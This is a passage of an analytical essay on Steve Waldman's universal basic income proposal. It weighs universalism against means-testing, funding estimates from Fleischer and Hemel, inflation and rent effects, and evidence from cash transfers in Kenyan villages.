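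The same passage also criticizes "equal public transfers to all", which fairly describes a UBI and so is a problem for Waldman. He quotes it anyway and explains why he thinks equal payments can be a mistake. An unemployment benefit that covers a waiter's rent won't cover an architect's mortgage. If everyone gets the waiter's benefit, the architect has to rely on her own savings and loses interest in the public program. Benefits that replace lost earnings therefore have to rise with earnings.

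Waldman answers that some needs don't rise with earnings. Medicare offers rich and poor much the same package, and family allowances usually pay the same for every child, yet both are popular with the middle class. He puts a UBI in this group. This answer is not entirely convincing, because he also describes a UBI as primarily insurance against a bad income, which was the architect's problem.

Waldman has a better defense in his plan to keep unemployment, disability and retirement programs as supplements that vary with income. Korpi and Palme favored a similar design, the "encompassing" model found in Sweden, Norway and Finland, which combined a basic benefit for everyone with insurance linked to earnings. Their paper can therefore support a UBI that sits alongside earnings-related insurance, but not one that replaces it. It also suggests that the earnings-related part is what keeps the middle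 class loyal, in which case adding a UBI might do little for the coalition Waldman hopes to build.

The finding is less secure than it seemed in 1998. Korpi and Palme compared incomes in only eleven countries in the 1980s, and the Nordic ones also had strong unions. In *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (2013), Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist found that the relationship between targeting and redistribution had become very weak, and that if anything, countries that targeted more redistributed more.

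Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël defended the paradox in *The Case for Welfare State Universalism* (2018). They measured universalism by how programs work, including how much of social spending is means-tested, and found that more universal systems still redistribute more. The measure matters because a flat pension for every retiree can look "targeted" in income data when many retirees have low incomes. This evidence suggests that universal programs can be generous to the poor, but making a program universal won't necessarily make it generous.

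### Income without a contribution

Dan Kervick, commenting on the 2014 post, objected to the principle of a UBI. He wrote that a nation's output comes from its people's work, so able-bodied people should not be entitled to a share unless they contribute. He thought that paying people whether or not they contributed would weaken national solidarity. He wanted the government to organize large-scale work instead, in areas such as energy, transport and housing.

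The economist J.W. Mason replied with a list of questions. Should 16-year-olds have to work, or healthy 75-year-olds? May one spouse support another who stays at home? May anyone live off investments? Almost everyone accepts income without work in some of these cases, and Mason concluded that Kervick objected to it only when it came from something other than property, family or membership of an approved group such as students or retirees.

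Kervick could answer that most of these exceptions are justified, since retirees have usually worked and parents at home are raising children. The heir who lives off investments is harder for him to explain. If society tolerates the heir, it needs a reason other than lack of contribution to refuse a poor person $500 a month. But someone who believes people should contribute could also conclude that society should tax the heir more heavily.

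Waldman's positive reason for the payment, given in his slides, is that everyone has inherited the same technology. No one owns the know-how that has accumulated since the nineteenth century, but in modern markets its rewards increasingly go to a few winners. He sees no evidence that today's winners work harder than the great innovators of the past, so he thinks their larger rewards are due to chance and unnecessary to the economy. He would give everyone a property right in an equal share of part of the nation's output. The payments would look exactly like a UBI, and people would receive them as shareholders do.

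This is a good answer to the claim that output comes only from current work. But it doesn't establish how large the share should be, and the inherited knowledge came from all over the world, so it is hard to see why only Americans should receive the dividend. It also doesn't show that the dividend should be cash. Mason, who found Waldman's case against means-testing very strong, pointed out that a government can provide services or send checks, and can do either for everyone or only for the poor. Kervick could accept the case for a dividend and still want the government to spend the money on trains.

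Waldman wrote in 2014 that workers would naturally resent others who lived comfortably on their taxes. This is partly why he wanted affluence, perhaps from robots, to come before work became optional. To limit resentment until then, he relied on workers getting the same modest UBI as everyone else, and on most of them gaining more from it than they paid in tax.

A commenter, tew, asked for the arithmetic behind that second claim. If five adults earn nothing, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $130,000, a 20% tax on their earnings would pay for a UBI of $10,000 each, and everyone who earns less than the average of $50,000 would come out ahead. Three of the five adults would gain, but only two of the four workers would, because the person without earnings pulls the average down. With a more progressive tax, the worker on $50,000 would also gain. So Waldman is probably right about a UBI that the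 rich largely pay for, but he goes too far in saying that the claim holds under nearly any plausible way of financing one.

### Was it the most achievable remedy?

In the 2014 post, Waldman called a UBI "by far the most probable and politically achievable" of the policies that might deal effectively with inequality and stagnation. He noted that gay marriage and legal marijuana had seemed impossible until shortly before then. His main reason was that Americans had lost trust in government, and a UBI requires the government only to send out identical checks and leave the rest to individuals and markets. He thought this would appeal to libertarians and to the many mainstream politicians who share some of their instincts, whereas a revival of American unions struck him as utopian.

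A commenter called Paine doubted that gay marriage and marijuana were useful precedents, because people in corporate boardrooms would not view a UBI the same way. That seems right, since neither reform required a large new tax. Sawicky distrusted the libertarians because he thought they wanted to shrink the welfare state and would use a UBI to get rid of existing programs, many of which Waldman wants to keep. An alliance between Waldman and the libertarians might break down once they tried to draft a bill.

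The political theorists Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk made a more basic objection in *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018). They argued that a UBI large enough to free people from having to take bad jobs would cost employers and the wealthy a great deal, so they would fight it, and only an organized working class could beat them. To win a UBI, workers would therefore already need the power it was supposed to give them. OnLabor's *Should Labor Law Reform Advocates Support a UBI* raises a similar doubt. It replies to two writers who had urged UBI supporters to back labor law reform, and argues that the writers' own comments largely undermine the case for a UBI.

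Waldman can partly avoid this problem because he asks for only $500 to $1,000 a month, which would provoke less opposition than a payment that people could live on comfortably. But a smaller payment, though easier to pass, also does less for someone who wants to refuse a bad job. He needs an amount large enough to change how workers bargain and small enough that employers will tolerate it, and he gives no reason to think such an amount exists.

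Events since 2014 have not supported the forecast. Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, and dropped out after the first two states voted. The pandemic checks showed that Congress could send cash to most of the country in an emergency. In 2021 Congress went further and paid most families at least $3,000 a year per child, including families with no earnings. Sawicky, who still called a UBI a "pipe dream", thought making these payments permanent would be a very big deal. Congress let them expire at the end of the year.

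However, Waldman was comparing a basic income with a revival of unions, and American unions have not revived either. In 2025, Congress adopted one small program that follows his rule of identical payments. The federal government will deposit $1,000 in an investment account for every citizen born from 2025 through 2028, whatever the parents earn. The child cannot withdraw the money before turning 18, so it will not help parents turn down a bad job.

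## Which programs it would replace, who would pay, and what would happen to prices

Sawicky suspected that libertarians would use a UBI to dismantle the welfare state. Waldman himself lists only a few programs to abolish in the September 2014 Interfluidity essay: food stamps, the mortgage interest deduction and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the small cash program that replaced AFDC in 1996.

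Waldman objects to food stamps and TANF because they are means-tested. He calls the mortgage deduction regressive and expects most households to gain more from a UBI than they would lose in tax breaks. He would keep the health programs because he thinks markets organize health care badly. *The Architecture of a Basic Income* (2020), by the tax scholars Fleischer and Hemel, gives a practical reason to keep them. In some states, the average premium for an individual health plan would use up an entire UBI of $500 a month.

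Waldman would also keep unemployment, disability and retirement benefits as "income-varying supplements" to the UBI, because a flat payment can't replace an architect's lost salary. At the end of 2017, the average retired worker received $1,404 a month from Social Security. With a UBI of $1,000, the government could cut that benefit to $404, which would leave the retiree no better off, or keep paying the full $1,404 on top. Waldman doesn't specify which he means. Fleischer and Hemel estimate that even with a UBI of $500, making retirees choose between the two payments would save about $240 billion a year.

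Abolishing food stamps could also hurt some of the people Waldman most wants to help. In 2018 a family of four could get up to $640 a month in food stamps. If only adults qualified for a UBI of $500, a single mother of three who had been getting the maximum benefit would lose $140 a month, plus any TANF she received. With a UBI of $1,000, she would gain $360, minus any TANF she lost. So at the bottom of his range, Waldman would need to pay children too, or keep food stamps.

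### Cash or services

J.W. Mason pointed out that opposing means tests doesn't settle whether to give cash or services, and he made the case for services in *Why Not Just Mail Out Checks?* (2014). Many governments provide schooling and health insurance, but very few provide clothes or restaurant meals. Mason takes this as a hint that markets do badly at the things governments usually provide. He also wants a surgeon to think about the operation, not the fee. And he suspects that parents with vouchers would find it harder to act together than the same number of parents at a public school, who can organize through its parent-teacher association.

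Waldman agrees with some of this. In the slides, he says governments should supply goods directly where they can't get private firms to compete. The two differ more over what the American government can manage. Waldman thought in 2014 that public housing and single-payer health care were out of reach, and that Americans were right to distrust their government. Mason replies that even a market economy needs some officials who do their jobs honestly, including whoever sends out the checks, and he asks why, if we can trust those officials, we can't also trust doctors and teachers.

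Mason says in the comments under the post that he would support a UBI on top of existing social insurance, but that if it replaced some programs, it would matter which ones. None of the three programs on Waldman's list is a universal public service, so Waldman isn't proposing the trade that worried Mason. But the tax money for a UBI could pay for many services instead.

### The gross cost and the net cost

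If the United States has 270 million adults, paying each $500 a month would cost $1.62 trillion a year, and paying each $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion. The totals would be somewhat lower if only citizens qualified.

Ending the three programs Waldman would replace would cover little of this cost. Fleischer and Hemel put food stamps at $70 billion and TANF at $17 billion in 2018, and the mortgage interest deduction at $34 billion in 2019, for a total of $121 billion. Even if that total had doubled since then, it would pay for only 15% of the cheaper version.

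The net cost is much lower than the gross cost, because most people would pay new taxes and get much of the money back. In the earlier example, a 20% tax on five adults pays for a UBI of $10,000 each. Only the person on $130,000 pays more than they receive, and the difference of $16,000 is the net cost. The other $34,000 of the $50,000 gross cost goes back to the people who paid it.

The gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate. Someone earning $50,000 breaks even overall but now loses 20 cents of each extra dollar to the tax.

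Fleischer and Hemel worked out a detailed plan to fund a UBI of $500 a month for citizens and lawful permanent residents of all ages, who numbered 314 million in 2018. The table shows their calculations.

| Step | Amount | Left to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | | $1,884 billion |
| End food stamps, TANF, the nutrition program for mothers and young children, unemployment insurance and rent vouchers | $158 billion | $1,726 billion |
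| End the EITC and the child tax credit | $196 billion | $1,530 billion |
| Cut disability benefits and aid to poor elderly and disabled people by a third | $68 billion | $1,462 billion |
| Change the tax treatment of Social Security benefits | $38 billion | $1,424 billion |
| Tax carbon at about $36 a ton | $190 billion | $1,234 billion |

They divide the remaining $1,234 billion by all personal and corporate income, about $13.2 trillion, and get a surtax of 9.3%. Ending four large tax breaks, including those for mortgages and employer health insurance, would reduce it to 7.1%. With a 10% surtax, a single person with an income below $60,000 would come out ahead, as would a family of four with an income below $240,000.

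They concede that 9.3% is almost certainly too low, because people would respond to the higher taxes. The carbon tax would also raise less as emissions fell. And Waldman would keep the unemployment insurance that they abolish.

Doubling the payment from $500 to $1,000, the two ends of a range Waldman treats as modest, would more than double the surtax. The gross cost would rise by another $1,884 billion, but the savings from abolished programs would not increase. That would leave $3,118 billion to fund, which needs a surtax of about 24%.

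### How much income to share

Waldman's tradeoff between social cohesion and private incentives depends on how much income the government shares out. Suppose it taxes all income at a rate *t* and divides the money equally. Each person then ends up with

(1 − *t*) × their own income + *t* × the average income.

The average in the five-person example is $50,000. At a 20% rate, the poorest person ends up with $10,000 and the richest with $114,000. At 50% they have $25,000 and $90,000, and at 100% everyone has $50,000.

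These figures assume that people keep earning as much as before. If they earn less, the payment could start to shrink long before the rate reaches 100%. If raising the rate from 50% to 60% reduced the average income from $50,000 to $40,000, the UBI would fall from $25,000 to $24,000.

Waldman says the United States is now at 0%, which is true only of a UBI. The country already redistributes a great deal through Social Security, Medicare and other programs, and a UBI tax would come on top of the taxes that pay for them. Someone who already loses 35 cents of an extra dollar would lose about 44 cents with Fleischer and Hemel's surtax.

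### Why a balanced budget can still raise prices

People usually call a program "funded" if new taxes and spending cuts match its cost. Waldman says they use this rule because it is simple, not because it is true. In his view, a government that issues its own money faces two real limits. It may have to choose between inflation and high interest rates, and people may lose confidence in its currency and debt and rush to sell them. He thinks full funding makes such a rush less likely but doesn't guarantee stable prices.

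Waldman gives the example of a 4% surtax on incomes above $5 million. The government would use 20% of the money to pay off debt and 80% to build schools. He expects prices to rise even though the national debt would fall.

The reason is that people differ in their propensity to spend, the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends rather than saves. Suppose it is 10% for people with such high incomes. When the government takes $100 from them, they spend $10 less. The government then spends $80 on builders and materials and pays the other $20 to bondholders, who presumably put nearly all of it into other investments. Total spending rises by about $70. Builders build more if they are short of work, or charge more if they are already busy.

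Waldman thinks a dollar of UBI adds less to inflation than a dollar the government spends directly on goods and services, because recipients save some of it. He thinks it adds about as much as a dollar of Social Security, and more than a dollar of income tax cuts or deductions, which go mostly to people who save more.

Suppose UBI recipients spend 80% of an extra dollar on average and income tax payers spend 50%. If income tax alone pays for a UBI, each $100 transferred adds $80 of spending and removes $50, so total spending rises by $30. If the government pays for it by cutting Social Security instead, the cut removes about as much spending as the UBI adds. Replacing food stamps might even reduce total spending, since it would take money from people who spend nearly all of it and spread it across the whole population.

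For the rest of the talk, Waldman assumes that a mix of new taxes and cuts to other transfers would keep prices stable. His own ranking makes that doubtful. In Fleischer and Hemel's plan, cuts to other benefits cover only 22% of the cost, and taxes cover the rest. Given the propensities above, this mix would add roughly $440 billion a year to spending. The true figure would probably be smaller, because their surtax also falls on people who spend most of what they earn. The consumption taxes Waldman had come to favor by 2026 would hold spending down more, but they would also raise the prices shoppers pay.

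Bryan Willman, a commenter on the 2014 essay, argued that inflation would eventually wipe out the value of a UBI unless it redistributed money. But equal payments redistribute even if the government prints the money. Suppose it prints $50,000 and splits it equally among the five adults, whose earnings total $250,000, and the economy can't produce any more. Prices rise by 20%. The person with no earnings now has $10,000, which buys what $8,333 bought before. The person earning $130,000 now has $140,000, which buys what about $116,700 did. Inflation has worked like a tax, but the government couldn't do this every year without continual inflation, which is a good reason to use actual taxes.

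### When extra spending is welcome

In April 2014, Waldman wrote on Interfluidity that price increases caused by ordinary people having more to spend are "the best kind of inflation". Inflation was very low at the time, and the Federal Reserve was holding its interest rate near zero.

In secular stagnation, a central bank that has no room left to cut interest rates can buy bonds on a huge scale, but Waldman thinks this may destabilize finance and widen inequality. The government can also spend more, but he worries about corruption and "bridges to nowhere". If the government raised the UBI instead, citizens would decide where the money went. A progressive income tax could pay for the increase, so spending would rise without adding to the national debt. Waldman would make the increase large enough that the central bank had to raise interest rates above zero to control inflation, which would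 give it room to cut them in the next recession.

This argument works only when spending is too weak. In June 2022, when American consumer prices were 9% higher than a year earlier, a larger UBI would have made it harder for the Fed to bring inflation down.

Waldman also thinks a UBI would improve business investment. He names this argument after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets use knowledge no central planner could collect. Governments already subsidize investment through tax breaks on income from capital and guarantees for banks, but these subsidies help outside investors, who may know little about the businesses they finance. Waldman would rather firms invest their own profits. If people spend their UBI at a bakery every month, the owner earns the money for a second oven and learns that customers want more bread. Because the payments are permanent, the owner can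 expect the demand to last.

But a firm that has not yet sold anything has no profits to invest, so new companies would still need outside finance. A tax-funded UBI also moves customers from some firms to others, so the bakery may gain sales that a yacht builder loses. And a surtax on corporate income, like Fleischer and Hemel's, would take some of the profits that Waldman wants firms to invest.

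### Landlords and cheaper cities

In a comment on the April 2014 Interfluidity essay, neil21 asked why landlords wouldn't capture the money by raising rents. Waldman partly accepts this objection in the slides. He says property owners in San Francisco might capture much of the benefit as tenants used their larger incomes to outbid one another.

Landlords would be unlikely to capture all of a UBI. Suppose tenants want to spend 30% of any extra income on housing, and the city can't add any apartments. If each tenant gets another $1,000 a month, they bid rents up by about $300, and landlords end up with 30% of the UBI. They get less if the city can build more housing. High earners would have less to spend after paying taxes for the UBI, so rents would probably rise most for cheap apartments.

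Another commenter, stone, compared a UBI with housing benefit in Britain, where the government had agreed to pay poor tenants' market rents. When landlords charged more, the government paid more, so landlords could raise rents again. A UBI wouldn't create this cycle, because it stays the same whatever the landlord charges. But housing costs can absorb a large part of a rise in income even without such a subsidy. Mason, who thought the objection was a good one, cited a paper on American college graduates. According to the paper, rising housing costs in the cities where they tend to live had canceled about half of the apparent growth in their pay advantage between 1980 and 2000.

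In Interfluidity's *The economic geography of a universal basic income* (2016), Waldman responded to economists who wanted more Americans to move to a few highly productive cities. He doubted that those cities would ever build enough housing, and thought they might look productive partly because they attract talented people from elsewhere. He wanted prosperity to spread to more places, and argued that a UBI would help because everyone would get the same number of dollars wherever they lived.

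Suppose everything costs twice as much in Manhattan as in Cleveland, and a worker can earn $6,000 a month in Manhattan or $3,000 in Cleveland. The two salaries buy the same amount. With a UBI of $1,000 a month, the worker would have $4,000 in Cleveland or $7,000 in Manhattan, which buys only what $3,500 does in Cleveland, so Cleveland becomes the better choice. As some people choose cheaper cities, demand for housing in the expensive ones falls.

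The reasoning is sound, but the effect may be small. Waldman admits that many people stay put because of family, church or poverty. A commenter also pointed out that a UBI matters little to high earners, who would keep moving to the big cities while people with lower incomes left. That would ease rents but widen the gap between places. In the short run, a tenant in San Francisco would still face the higher rent.

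Waldman expects people who stay in poor towns to spend their UBI at local shops, whose owners and employees would then spend more themselves. A national UBI would bring money into these towns from richer places, but the taxes would reduce spending there, so the country as a whole would gain less than the towns.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) measured how a large, sudden inflow of cash affected local prices. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya, in three installments over eight months. Only households with thatched roofs, about a third of the total, were eligible.

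The study covered 653 villages, which were divided into groups of neighboring villages. In some groups, chosen at random, two-thirds of the villages took part, and in the others one-third did. Every qualifying household in a participating village got the money. The researchers could then see how the cash affected people who received none of it, including people in nearby villages.

In the villages that took part, payments during the peak 12 months equaled more than 15% of a year's local output, yet prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Even in the month when the most money reached the area around a market, prices rose by an estimated 0.4%, and the researchers could rule out an increase much above 1%. After a year and a half, households that received nothing were spending 13% more, mostly because their wages had risen. Each dollar of transfers increased local economic activity by about $2.50.

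Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses could sell more without hiring anyone. The average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour, and many were run by the owner alone. This fits Waldman's view that extra spending has little effect on prices when an economy has unused capacity. The results fit his argument about investment less well, because businesses barely increased their investment even though their sales rose sharply. But the households had received a one-time payment, and Waldman's argument depends on customers' extra income being permanent.

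Donors outside the area funded the transfers in Kenya, so villagers didn't have to cut their own spending to pay for them. A UBI funded by taxes on Americans would add much less to total activity for each dollar paid out. It should also put less pressure on prices, which makes the small price increase in Kenya more reassuring. But the program was tiny compared with the Kenyan economy, so the central bank had no reason to respond, while a UBI that noticeably raised spending across the United States could lead the Fed to raise interest rates. The researchers also tracked the prices of goods such as food, household items and livestock, so the experiment doesn't show how a UBI would affect rents in a crowded city.
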